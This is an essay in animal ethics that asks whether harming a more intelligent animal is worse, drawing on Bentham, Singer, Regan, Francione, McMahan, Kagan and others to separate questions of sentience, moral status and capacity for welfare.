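# Does the wrongness of mistreating an animal depend on how intelligent it is?

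## The question and the terms it needs

Animal ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with how people ought to treat other animals. One of its long-running disputes is whether intelligence affects how wrong it is to harm an animal. Many people think that harming a more intelligent animal is worse. Others reply that intelligence has nothing to do with the wrong, and that if it did, cruelty to less intelligent animals would be permissible. In *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, Robert C. Jones says that belief in a link is common, but that most people who hold it cannot say which mental abilities matter, or why those and not others.

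Suppose someone burns a chimpanzee, a pig, a chicken and a fish with a hot iron for fun. The burns are equally deep, nobody else finds out, and all four animals recover. Are the four acts equally wrong? If burning the chimpanzee is worse than burning the fish, what makes it worse?

Someone who ranks animals by how wrong it is to mistreat them, with the chimpanzee first and the fish last, has also put them in roughly the usual order of intelligence. But that order also matches other things, such as how closely the animals are related to humans, how recognisable their distress is, and how sure scientists are that they feel pain. Any of these could explain the judgement.

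The case is also ambiguous, because equal burns may not cause equal pain. If the chimpanzee's burn hurts more, or if the chimpanzee spends the following weeks afraid of people with irons, then burning it may be worse for that reason alone, and intelligence would matter only through its effect on suffering. To find out whether intelligence matters in itself, we have to suppose that the animals also suffer equally, which is easy to stipulate but very hard to check in real animals.

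### Feeling and thinking

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A hen in pain from a burn is sentient, and so is a dog enjoying a patch of sun. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes it as the "capacity to have valenced experiences" (quoted in a review by Tague, 2024), where "valenced" means having a positive or negative feel.

Sentience takes more than a reaction to damage. Jones describes human pain as a process with at least two stages. First, receptors called nociceptors detect an injury and send a signal to the spinal cord, which triggers a reflex. The person feels something unpleasant only when the signal reaches the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. An animal could in principle have the reflex without the feeling, so flinching does not prove that it feels pain. Whether the fish in the example is sentient is less disputed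 than it once was, and Jones reports a broad scientific consensus that fish are sentient, though some sceptics remain. Birch is more cautious. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog summary of the book, he counts all vertebrates as "sentience candidates", meaning that there is a reasonable chance they are sentient, even if nobody can establish it with certainty.

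Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Pigs show some intelligence when they use a mirror to get information about their surroundings, as Broom and colleagues found in 2009. The term "cognitive capacities" is broader and includes intelligence, self-awareness, memory and a sense of the future. Western scrub jays, for instance, remember which foods they have hidden, where, and when. Hens can wait for a delayed reward and anticipate what is coming.

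These abilities do not fit neatly on one scale. In the mirror test, researchers mark a part of the animal's body that it cannot easily see and watch whether it touches the mark more often when it has a mirror. In Jones's survey of the evidence, chimpanzees and magpies pass, but pigs have not. Calling one species "more intelligent" than another is therefore a rough summary, and an argument that relies on the ranking is imprecise too.

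Sentience and intelligence can occur without each other, at least in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a "philosophical Vulcan", a being that is conscious and can reason but has no emotions. (The Vulcans of *Star Trek* have emotions but suppress them.) Such a being could plan a journey or prove a theorem without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Birch thinks it would still count morally, on grounds other than sentience, as SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024) recounts. Newborn babies are a real example of the opposite combination. They can be in pain but cannot plan anything, and nothing in the idea of pain requires whoever feels it to be good at solving problems.

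Bees may be a natural example of the gap between intelligence and the capacity to feel, or at least of a gap in what scientists know. Jones cites some evidence that bees have a form of memory for particular past events, along with other impressive abilities, despite their very small brains. But whether any insect feels pain remains unsettled, and evidence that an animal is clever is not automatically evidence that it feels.

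Still, sentience and intelligence often go together in nature. Both depend on a nervous system of some complexity, and some kinds of suffering require cognitive capacities, since an animal has to anticipate the future to dread it. In Preposterous Universe's podcast interview *Jonathan Birch on Animal Sentience*, Birch describes sentience as the most basic and evolutionarily ancient layer of consciousness. If he is right, we would expect many animals to feel a good deal but reason only a little.

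### Who counts, and how much

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties of its own. A baby is a moral patient. It owes nobody anything, but a person who hurts it for fun wrongs the baby, not only its parents. Gruen and Monsó (2024), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make the general point: the beings that can recognise moral claims and the beings that can suffer moral wrongs are not the same group. (Some authors use the term more narrowly. For Jones, a moral patient is a being that lacks the ability to deliberate morally, which excludes ordinary adults.)

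A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, illustrates this with a coffee mug. Damaging the mug may wrong its owner, but it cannot wrong the mug. Moral standing does not come in degrees.

Moral status is how, and how much, a being with standing counts. On some views it comes in degrees. Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, use killing to illustrate what these degrees might look like: a very stringent presumption against killing an adult human, a strong but less stringent reason not to kill a dog, and only a very weak reason not to kill a fish. Killing a being with even the lowest status needs a justification, unlike throwing away a fingernail clipping, which has no standing.

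Philosophers use these terms inconsistently, which causes confusion. Jaworska and Tannenbaum use "moral status" both for counting at all and for counting to some degree, while other philosophers call the first "moral considerability" and the second "moral significance". Someone who writes that a chicken "has moral status" may therefore mean either that the chicken counts or that it counts as much as anyone else.

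### Cruelty, pain, confinement and killing

The person with the hot iron enjoys the animals' pain, which is cruelty in the plainest sense. People disagree about how much else the word covers. Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, favors a narrow definition. In *Some Thoughts on Cruelty*, Regan (1980) points out that a dentist can cause pain without being cruel, even when the pain is unnecessary and results from clumsiness. He concludes that cruelty in its clearest sense means enjoying the pain one causes. Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, also defines cruelty as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering, and attributes it to people more than to acts.

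Other definitions of cruelty include indifference to suffering as well as pleasure in it. Peter Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Character*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*, separates sadistic cruelty from brutish cruelty. A driver who runs down a dog for fun shows the first kind, and one who hits a dog and leaves it howling by the road to avoid being late for the hairdresser shows the second. *Don't be cruel* (2018), a paper on the ethics of meat, likewise treats many factory farming practices as "indifferent cruelty". The wider sense seems closer to how people talk. It is also more useful for asking whether a moral view permits cruelty, because a view that condemned only sadism would permit a great deal of indifferent mistreatment.

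On either definition, cruelty needs a victim that can suffer, but the victim need not be intelligent. Regan points out in *Causing Animal Pain, Taking Animal Life* that someone cannot be cruel to a machine, however furiously they attack it, because it cannot suffer.

When someone causes an animal pain for a purpose, the dispute is mostly about whether the purpose justifies the harm, and the agent's state of mind is secondary. In the Draize test, which Regan discusses in *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering* (1980), a technician drips a concentrated substance such as toothpaste into one eye of a rabbit, leaves the other eye alone, and measures the swelling, ulceration and blindness that follow. The technician may take no pleasure in this and may even hate it. Regan argues that the case for stopping such tests does not depend on anyone being cruel, and that campaigners who rest their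 case on cruelty give the experimenter an easy defence ("I don't enjoy it"). Counting indifference as cruelty weakens this defence but does not remove it, since a person can regret causing pain and still lack a good enough reason for causing it.

Confinement may be painless, and whether it then harms an animal depends on what makes a life go well. Gruen and Monsó describe some philosophers who accept depriving animals of freedom as long as the animals do not suffer, and others who consider freedom itself one of the goods of an animal's life. Cognitive capacities plausibly matter more to the harm of confinement than to the harm of a burn. An animal that understands its captivity will continue can be distressed by that prospect as well as by its present discomfort.

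Painless killing raises a separate issue because the victim feels nothing. Gruen and Monsó consider a seal that has lived freely and dies suddenly and painlessly to feed a human family through a hard winter. Killing the seal did not violate its interest in not suffering. It is less clear that the seal had an interest in its own future, whereas a human explorer who met the same family would have one. Carruthers argues that a person who is unmoved by an animal's painless death need not be cruel, because the animal had no long-term projects for death to cut short. Regan rejects the idea that killing is wrong because it frustrates a desire to go on living, since stopping a thief also frustrates a desire but does not wrong the thief.

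A claim about one kind of mistreatment may not hold for another. A person could consistently hold that a given pain matters equally in a chimpanzee and a chicken, that long confinement is usually worse for the chimpanzee, and that killing is much worse for the chimpanzee. Neither "intelligence matters" nor "intelligence doesn't matter" describes that position precisely. The hot iron case is about cruelty, so an answer to it doesn't settle the ethics of slaughter.

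### Three questions that look like one

Someone who calls it worse to burn the chimpanzee than the chicken might be answering any of these:

- Does the chicken count at all? (This is about moral standing.)
- How much does a given amount of harm to the chicken count? (This is about moral status.)
- How much harm can the chicken suffer? (This is about its capacity for welfare.)

Schukraft reports that many conversations that are supposedly about moral status are really about capacity for welfare. The mix-up is easy to make because different answers can produce the same verdict. Schukraft suggests "status-adjusted welfare", meaning welfare weighted by the moral status of the animal concerned, as a common currency for such comparisons. With invented numbers, it works like this:

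| Assumption | Chimpanzee: harm × weight | Chicken: harm × weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chimpanzee suffers more; equal status | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| They suffer equally; the chicken has lower status | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| They suffer equally; the chicken has no standing | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

Two people who accept the top row and the middle row respectively will agree that burning the chimpanzee is twice as bad, and may never notice that they disagree about why. The disagreement shows up when the facts change. If research found that chickens suffer just as much from burns, the person who accepts the top row would have to call the two acts equally bad, while the other would not budge. Only in the bottom row does harm to the chicken drop out of the sum altogether. (The sum covers only the harm. It leaves out the motive, which is equally bad in all four burnings.)

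For the same reason, Jaworska and Tannenbaum warn against inferring an individual's moral status from how wrong an act is. It might be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's, but the two children have the same status. There may be a far stronger reason to save a human from death than to save a rabbit, but that could be entirely because the human loses more by dying.

An animal's capacity for welfare is the range of how well or badly its life can go. The distance between the best and worst states it can be in at a single moment is often called its "welfare range". Neither measures what the animal is feeling now. Schukraft gives the example of a pig in a gestation crate, a cage for breeding sows on factory farms. Her life can only go poorly in the crate, but people think her confinement is a tragedy because a pig's life can go much better. Similarly, a chimpanzee might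 have a wider range than a chicken and still feel no more pain from a particular burn.

### The main positions

Jeremy Bentham and, more recently, Peter Singer hold that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral standing. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, similar interests get equal weight, whoever has them. Immanuel Kant and some later philosophers, including Carruthers, base direct moral claims on reason. They say that burning any of the four animals is wrong because of what the act does to the person's character or reveals about it. Regan gives equal inherent value to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory and some sense of its own future. Many philosophers, including Singer, think that intelligence changes what an animal stands to lose, especially by dying, but not how much a similar interest counts. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan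 rejects unitarianism, his name for the view that all beings with standing have the same status. He defends a hierarchy in which animals count for less than people and some animals count for less than others.

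## The step from low intelligence to permission to harm

In 2013 the Associated Press ran a story headlined "Pigs smart as dogs? Activists pose the question" about The Someone Project, a campaign to change how people see farmed animals. Marc Bekoff, a biologist who studies animal minds and an adviser to the project, objected to the question. In *Are Pigs as Smart as Dogs and Does It Really Matter?*, Bekoff (2013) replied that intelligence is hard to define and a bad guide to suffering. He added that comparing species is a slippery slope, because some people claim that smarter animals suffer more and that it is okay to use the "dumber" ones in invasive and abusive ways. An essay of his in Vox Populi (2024) repeats the warning.

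Bekoff is worried about what people will do with the comparison. A stronger complaint is that anyone who ties the wrong to intelligence has to allow cruelty to unintelligent animals, whether or not they ever act on it. This is the license objection:

1. If the wrongness of harming an animal depended on its intelligence, cruelty to unintelligent animals would be permissible.
2. Cruelty to unintelligent animals is not permissible.
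3. So the wrongness of harming an animal does not depend on its intelligence.

The argument is valid, and hardly anyone in this debate rejects premise 2. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) holds that torturing an animal for no reason would be egregiously wrong even if it did not harm the torturer's character. Philosophers who think that animals have no direct moral claims usually condemn the torture too, on other grounds. The remaining question is whether premise 1 is true, which depends on what "depended" means.

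### What "depends" can mean

Suppose an animal's intelligence is enough to make it wrong to hurt it without a good reason. Pigs are intelligent, so it is wrong to hurt them without a good reason. Nothing follows about animals that aren't intelligent. To infer that harming an animal is not wrong because it is not intelligent is to commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. It is like arguing that Rex is not a dog because all spaniels are dogs and Rex is not a spaniel. Rex could be another breed of dog, and similarly there may be other reasons not to burn a chicken, most obviously that it hurts the chicken. On this reading, premise 1 is false.

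Now suppose intelligence is necessary, so that harming an animal is wrong only if the animal is intelligent. The reverse inference is then valid, premise 1 is true, and the license objection succeeds if some animals fall below the required level. A great many animals can learn from experience, so the view permits little cruelty if it requires only that. If it requires an ability to reflect on reasons, perhaps only humans meet the requirement.

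The argument also depends on what intelligence is supposed to be necessary for. Kant and Carruthers base direct moral claims on reason, but they can still accept premise 2 because they condemn cruelty to a chicken on grounds of character. To answer them, the objector would have to add that the cruelty wrongs the chicken, which is more contested than premise 2.

I suspect that most people who think burning a chimpanzee is worse than burning a chicken mean instead that wrongness comes in degrees and rises with intelligence. If so, it follows only that burning the chicken is less wrong. Stealing ten dollars is less wrong than stealing a thousand, but that doesn't make it permissible to steal ten. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a conclusion of this form in *Suffering and Moral Status*. He leans towards the view that causing an animal to suffer may be less seriously wrong than causing a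 person to suffer equally, but finds it hard to believe that the animal's suffering could matter *much* less.

To get from "less wrong" to "permissible", we need something extra. One possibility is that at some low level of intelligence the suffering stops counting altogether. But a view that counts some suffering for less doesn't have to count any of it for nothing. McMahan imagines "unconnected individuals", beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. He thinks that such a being doesn't matter in itself, and that nothing would be lost if an exact duplicate replaced it. Even so, he thinks that its pain is bad and that there is a moral reason to stop the pain for the being's own sake. In his account, higher moral status adds to the reason that pain already provides, so a lack of status can't cancel that reason. (In the philosopher Michael Huemer's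 sketch of the economist Bryan Caplan's view, which Econlib (2016) published, the badness of pain starts out almost flat at the low end of intelligence. If that flat stretch also lies near zero, the view comes much closer to a license.)

The other possibility is that a benefit outweighs the harm. Lloyd describes a rule that a believer in hierarchy might adopt, under which nobody may inflict pain unless it produces some multiple of that amount in pleasure, and the multiple is larger for victims of higher status. This rule could forbid an experiment on chimpanzees but allow it on mice, even if it hurt both equally. So the degree view does permit some harm, and this is close to what Bekoff was worried about, since he was talking about using animals for human purposes.

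The objector could retreat to this weaker complaint. The new premise 1 would be that if wrongness rises with intelligence, some harms that we may not inflict on clever animals are permissible to inflict on less clever ones. That seems true. But the new premise 2 would have to be that no harm is permissible for less clever animals and impermissible for clever ones, and many people would reject that. Although Lloyd thinks that all or almost all animals have the same status, he grants that many people probably find it permissible to kill one healthy rabbit for its organs to save five other rabbits, and impermissible to do the same with humans. That case is about killing, and intuitions about pain may differ. Still, the argument now starts from a disputed claim about trade-offs instead of the wrongness of cruelty.

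The people Bekoff describes start from the claim that smarter animals suffer more. Bekoff answers that there are no sound scientific reasons to believe this and that the opposite might be true. He may be right, but even if mice do suffer less than dogs, it doesn't follow that it is okay to make mice suffer.

### Why people hear a license anyway

The reverse inference is often a mistake, but it is easy to make, and linguists have studied a close relative of it. A parent says, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Strictly speaking, the child might get five dollars without mowing the lawn, but would be foolish to expect it. Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, takes this example from Geis and Zwicky, who in 1971 gave the name "conditional perfection" to the pattern in which a listener hears "if" as "if and only if". Nadathur (2015), in *Towards an explanatory account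 of conditional perfection*, notes that the pattern is related to denying the antecedent.

The effect depends on what else the speaker might have said. Evcen, Bale and Barner describe a setting in which mowing the lawn, doing the dishes and cleaning the pool could each earn a reward. In that setting, saying that Mary will receive $5 if she mows the lawn suggests that mowing is the only way for her to earn it.

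"It's wrong to hurt pigs, because they're clever" seems to work in a similar way, though this is only an analogy, since the research is about "if" and not "because". The speaker could have said that pigs feel pain, but chose to mention cleverness instead. A listener can reasonably conclude that cleverness is what counts, and that the speaker has no objection to hurting chickens.

What triggers the effect is less clear. Von Fintel proposed that listeners treat the stated condition as the complete list of conditions when it answers a question that the conversation is about. Cariani and Rips tested this in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*. According to Rips (2017), the results fit the idea that listeners treat the list as complete, but not the idea that background questions cause them to do so.

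Context can also block the inference. Cariani and Rips point out that a parent who has just promised a child five dollars for tidying a room can offer the same for another chore without suggesting that there is only one way to earn the money. A campaigner can similarly praise an animal's intelligence and then say that protection shouldn't depend on it. Cappiello (2018) does this in *New Study Says Dogs Are Not as Smart as You Think*, a post for the campaign group Mercy For Animals, after mentioning that pigs can play video games. The added statement blocks the inference that animals thought less intelligent, such as chickens, don't deserve protection, though a reader might then wonder why the post brought up intelligence.

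### Intelligence as evidence that an animal can feel

One good reason to mention the video games is that they could be evidence of sentience. In an interview with Marshall, in *Ethics without principles*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives the example of a gun found in a butler's cupboard. The gun is a reason to believe the butler is guilty, but its presence there doesn't make him guilty. Similarly, clever behaviour might be a reason to believe an animal is sentient, while burning it is wrong entirely because of the pain.

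An animal's lack of cleverness is some evidence that it is not sentient, because if passing a test makes sentience more likely, failing it must make sentience less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a little-studied species has a 50% chance of being sentient, and that 60% of sentient species would pass a certain learning test, compared with 20% of non-sentient species. Passing would raise the chance that the species is sentient to 75%, and failing would lower it to about 33%. A one-in-three chance of causing agony does not make it acceptable to burn the animal with a hot iron. If we were already 99% sure that the species was sentient, failing the test would only lower that to 98%.

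Bekoff's advice not to use intelligence to assess suffering seems right for pigs and dogs. As he says, all mammals share the neural architecture that underlies their emotional lives, and compared with that, a puzzle score is very weak evidence of whether they can feel. The advice seems too strong for animals such as insects, where sentience itself is in doubt and any evidence might help. Bekoff doesn't entirely follow it himself, since he calls mice, rats and chickens "very smart and emotional" when he complains that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves them out.

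### Holding the suffering fixed

One can also argue more directly that intelligence is irrelevant, without the license objection. If two victims suffer equally but one is much more intelligent, and hurting that one is no worse, then intelligence makes no difference in itself. McMahan finds this thought in the philosopher David DeGrazia, who asks how intelligence could affect how much a given amount of pain matters, and in Singer's remark that "pain is pain".

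Kagan compares a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and thinks it matters more to relieve the human. Lloyd agrees, but for a different reason. A toothache gets in the way of friendships, learning and other valuable things that a mouse could never do, so the human has more to lose. Lloyd suggests instead comparing a human and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular. The pain is equal and unexpected, and both forget it at once. Lloyd thinks the human's pain in this case is no more important than the dog's.

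McMahan gives a much more severe example from his own experience with kidney stones. At times the pain seemed to fill his whole consciousness and shut out thought, and he thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could feel something almost identical. Suppose he and the animal are both in this state, and a stranger who can help only one of them flips a coin and helps the animal. McMahan could complain that people should show some partiality to each other, or that he was missing more because of the pain than the animal was. But he doubts he could say in good faith that the stranger should have chosen him because of his higher moral status.

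I find these cases fairly persuasive about stubbed toes and kidney stones, but generalising from them to all suffering is a problem. The best-known argument that generalises in this way is about killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts James Rachels's example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

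In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that this kind of reasoning assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That would be true if each factor contributed a fixed amount and the wrongness of an act were the sum of those amounts. But the factors might combine in another way, such as by multiplication. If the total bill for a party is the ticket price multiplied by the number of guests, the ticket price makes no difference to the bill when no guests come, but it would be odd to conclude that ticket prices never affect bills.

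Real reasons can interact too. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling) quotes an example from John Horty in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives a moral example from Kant, on whose view happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Brown thinks that Kagan has refuted only a naive version of additivity, which counts overlapping parts twice. But the repaired version is consistent with the Kantian view, so it no longer guarantees that a factor makes the same difference everywhere, and it doesn't support generalising from a single pair of cases.

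Kagan's other objection is that a second pair of cases may support the opposite conclusion. McMahan offers something like this for animals when he compares a person with an unconnected individual in equal pain. He finds it hard to believe that the reason not to hurt the person is no stronger than the reason not to hurt the other. Generalising from this comparison suggests that mental capacities affect how much suffering matters, whereas generalising from the kidney stones suggests that they never do. But the two comparisons don't vary quite the same capacities, because an unconnected individual lacks memory and desire as well as intelligence, while a dog has both memory and desire. One could hold, as McMahan considers doing, that capacities affect how much suffering matters only below some low threshold.

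The harm in Lloyd's stubbed toe example may also be too minor to show whether status matters. Lloyd concedes that status might matter only for harms above a certain severity, or that the badness of a harm might grow as (1 + ε)^(mh), where *h* is the amount of pain, *m* reflects the victim's status and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01 and the human's status is 10 and the dog's is 5, a pain of size 1 has a badness of about 1.10 for the human and 1.05 for the dog, which are too close for us to tell apart intuitively. For a pain of size 100, the figures are about 21,000 and 145. The kidney stones example is a better test of such views, because the pain is severe and the difference in status still doesn't obviously matter.

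Defenders of additivity also have a reply to Kagan. Keeling notes that they can often explain an apparent interaction as a mistake about which reasons are basic. In the running example, perhaps discomfort is the only basic reason, and heat and rain matter only because they affect it. A defender of independence can likewise say that suffering is the basic reason in the case of animals, and that intelligence matters only when it changes how much suffering there is. So Kagan shows that intelligence could affect how much equal suffering matters, but anyone who thinks it does still has to say where and why.

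Dancy's work suggests what that effect could be. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, sets out his distinctions with simple examples. That a woman is in trouble is a reason to help her, which Dancy calls a "favourer". That nobody else is around is no reason to help by itself, but it makes the existing reason stronger, so it is an "intensifier". An "enabler" is a condition without which the reason would not be a reason at all. A promise gives someone a reason to act, for instance, only if nobody forced them to make it. (Vorobej thinks that Dancy has more categories than he needs, but he keeps the idea that a fact can be irrelevant by itself and still strengthen a reason.)

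Intelligence could be an intensifier of this kind. It would then give nobody a reason not to burn a creature that feels nothing, but it would make it worse to burn a creature that feels pain. If the creature were less intelligent, its pain would still be a reason not to burn it, just as the woman still needs help when the street is full of people. Anyone who argues from low intelligence to permission to harm, without appealing to some outweighing benefit, has to treat intelligence as an enabler. On that view, a chicken's pain is no reason at all against burning it unless the chicken is also clever.

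## The view that the capacity to suffer is enough

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, argued in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that an animal's pain is a reason not to hurt it, whether or not the animal is intelligent. People mostly quote the footnote's last line, but the full note, which also circulates separately as *A Utilitarian View*, gives intelligence a larger role than that line suggests.

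### Bentham's footnote

Bentham says that human actions affect two kinds of beings that can be happy: humans, whom the law calls persons, and other animals, which "stand degraded into the class of things" because the ancient jurists neglected their interests. He argues that the law protects animals less than people, even allowing for differences in how much they feel, because laws grew out of mutual fear, and the less rational animals could not use fear to win protection as people did. Their lack of reason therefore explains the neglect, but he thinks nothing justifies it.

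He then distinguishes killing animals from tormenting them. He sees good reason to let people eat animals, since "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse." He argues that animals have none of our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery", and that slaughter usually is, and always could be, quicker and less painful than a natural death. He would also let people kill animals that threaten them. But he sees no reason to let people torment animals and several reasons to forbid it.

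Bentham appeals to a cognitive capacity, foresight, when he defends slaughter. This is consistent with the rest of the footnote, because foresight matters there only because it adds to what a victim suffers. But it may not support his conclusion about killing. Weltman's *Can They Suffer?* raises the objection that a painless death still deprives an animal of future pleasure, which a utilitarian ought to count.

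Bentham then compares the treatment of animals with slavery. He writes that most of humankind had been slaves, and that the law had treated them as England still treated animals. The French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. One day people may recognise that the number of an animal's legs, its hairy skin or its tail is an equally bad reason for abandoning it to one.

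Bentham considers whether reason or language could mark the boundary of moral concern, and answers that a grown horse or dog is far more rational, and better at communicating, than a newborn or even a month-old baby. He adds that it wouldn't matter if this were false, because the question is "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but ..."

These are two separate arguments. The comparison with the baby shows that a boundary based on reason would leave out some humans whom everyone wants to protect. An opponent could reply by looking for a mental ability that newborns have and dogs lack. The second argument makes that search pointless because, as Weltman reads it, even if babies were more rational than grown horses, this would do nothing to justify hurting a horse.

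The second argument matters more, but in the footnote Bentham mostly asserts it rather than defending it. Weltman traces it to Bentham's hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only good thing and pain the only bad thing. Someone who rejects that theory needs another reason to accept the claim. The claim is fairly plausible by itself, though, because we think a toddler's earache matters without first testing how well the toddler reasons.

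### Equal consideration

"Can they suffer?" is a yes-or-no question, so answering it can establish who counts but not how much. Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration addresses how much they count. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*, he takes the principle to mean that we must consider the interests of every being an action affects and give them "the same weight as the like interests of any other being".

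The principle does not require equal treatment. Singer (2023) explains this in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of part of the latest edition, using a 1792 parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. The philosopher Thomas Taylor anonymously published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which applied her reasoning to animals to make it look absurd. Singer accepts that women should vote and dogs should not, because women can make rational decisions about the future and dogs cannot. But he points out that small children can't vote either, and their interests still matter as much as anyone's. Concern for children may require us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only that we leave them with other pigs, enough food and room to run.

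We also can't use the principle to work out what anyone's interests are. When the chapter appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that a defender of slavery could claim to respect the interests of enslaved people by insisting that slavery was good for them. Another answered that Singer was only distinguishing equal consideration from equal treatment. That is a fair reading, but a farmer who sincerely believes that hens don't mind cages could still accept equal consideration and keep them caged.

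Singer's main argument starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. If the demand for equality depended on people being alike in these ways, we would have to drop it. Basing it on the races and the sexes being equal on average would make the case against racism and sexism depend on the outcome of scientific research. Singer concludes that equality is "a moral idea, not an assertion of fact".

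He finds the same thought in a letter by Thomas Jefferson. The recipient had written a book about the intellectual achievements of Black people, to refute the common belief that their abilities were limited. Jefferson hoped to see that belief refuted, but added that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Isaac Newton understood more than other people, and this did not make him the lord of their property or persons. (Singer notes that Jefferson never fully freed himself from his slaveholding background.)

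Singer's other example is Sojourner Truth, a Black feminist who spoke at a women's rights convention in the 1850s. Murti reproduces the passage in *Agenda for a New America*. Truth asked what intellect had to do with the rights of women or of Black people. She said that if her cup held only a pint and someone else's held a quart, it would be mean not to let her fill hers.

Jefferson denies that greater intelligence gives anyone a right to rule over others, while Truth says that even if some people have less ability, they still have a claim to what they can use. She allows that a smaller cup holds less. Neither remark quite amounts to equal consideration, which adds that interests of the same size count equally, whoever has them.

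Singer then applies the argument to animals, asking how greater intelligence can entitle humans to exploit them if it does not entitle one human to use another. An opponent has to explain why intelligence matters between species when it doesn't matter within ours. One answer is that only a minimum level of intelligence matters, which nearly all adults reach. But babies don't reach it, as Bentham saw. Another is that being human is what matters, a view Singer calls "speciesism" and compares to racism.

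He also describes a secondary form of speciesism, in which people give more weight to the interests of some animals, such as dogs, than to similar interests of others, such as pigs. In the preface to the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer (1975) mentions that the US Defense Department caused an outcry by testing lethal gases on beagles and offered to use rats instead. Singer was "not appeased". Replacing the beagles does not reduce the suffering if the gas hurts a rat as much as a beagle.

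This view assumes we can tell when two interests are alike. Singer concedes that comparisons of suffering across species will never be precise, but thinks rough ones are enough. Even if we stopped hurting animals only where they clearly had far more at stake than we did, we would have to change farming, experiments, hunting and zoos radically. Rough comparisons do seem to be enough for the worst practices, where the human benefit is small and the suffering is severe. They don't help much with closer cases, such as choosing between a painful test on one monkey and the same test on thirty mice.

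### Francione on using animals

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, also thinks that sentience is enough, but he draws a stricter conclusion. In *A Note on Humanlike Intelligence and Moral Value* (2011), a post on the website Abolitionist Approach, he objects to news stories implying that animals gain moral value when scientists discover that they are intelligent. He thinks we value intelligence for its own sake only because we are human, and that if we were birds, we would value flying in the same way.

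Francione's main example is a brain surgeon and a janitor. We pay the surgeon more because we value the surgeon's skill more. But nobody would think it more acceptable to take the janitor's organs by force, or to perform a painful experiment on the janitor against their will. Francione holds that the two are equal when it comes to not being used as a resource for others, and that all sentient beings are equal in this way too.

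The words "for that purpose" are important. Francione accepts that great apes may have interests that dogs and fish lack. In *Do Chimpanzees, Dolphins, and Elephants Matter More?* (2013), he also accepts that cognitive ability is relevant to choosing a history professor. But he then makes a broader claim, that a chicken matters morally as much as an elephant, which doesn't follow. A chicken and an elephant could have the same right not to become food even if a year alone in a cage would be much worse for the elephant.

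The example of the surgeon and the janitor is convincing about people, but it may not extend to chickens, because the surgeon and the janitor can both reason. Someone who thinks that a basic ability to reason protects people from being used could agree with Francione about the janitor and disagree about the chicken. Francione says that stopping at humans would be speciesist, so he needs Singer's argument, or something like it, to extend his conclusion to other animals.

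Francione and Singer disagree about killing. Francione thinks that every sentient being has an interest in continuing to live. Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, treats an animal's death as less significant if the animal is not a "person", meaning a being capable of foresight and planning.

They also disagree about trade-offs. Singer is a utilitarian, so he gives like interests equal weight and then asks which action has the best results overall. Suppose a painful experiment on a hundred rats would cure a disease that kills thousands of children. Equal consideration doesn't rule out the experiment, just as it doesn't rule out harming a few humans to prevent much greater harm to others. Francione rejects such use unless there is "compulsion or necessity". His position protects animals more firmly, but how firmly depends on what counts as necessity. In his view, taste clearly doesn't. He compares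 eating meat to the dogfighting of the American football player Michael Vick, which upset people because it made animals suffer for amusement.

### Animals that may feel nothing

The license objection seems to apply to this view as well, because sentience is also a mental capacity. Singer holds that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having interests. On his view, the reverse inference is therefore valid for sentience: if an animal cannot suffer or enjoy anything, nobody can wrong it. This may just permit cruelty to a different group of animals.

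The natural reply extends Regan's point that nobody can be cruel to a machine. A child who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, but a mouse would suffer if kicked. Singer makes a similar contrast between a possum and a tree in a valley that a new dam will flood. We can sensibly ask what drowning is like for the possum, even if we can only answer "It must be horrible", but there is nothing it is like to be a tree dying because its roots are under water. A boundary at sentience excludes only beings that are never in agony, while one at intelligence would exclude some animals that are.

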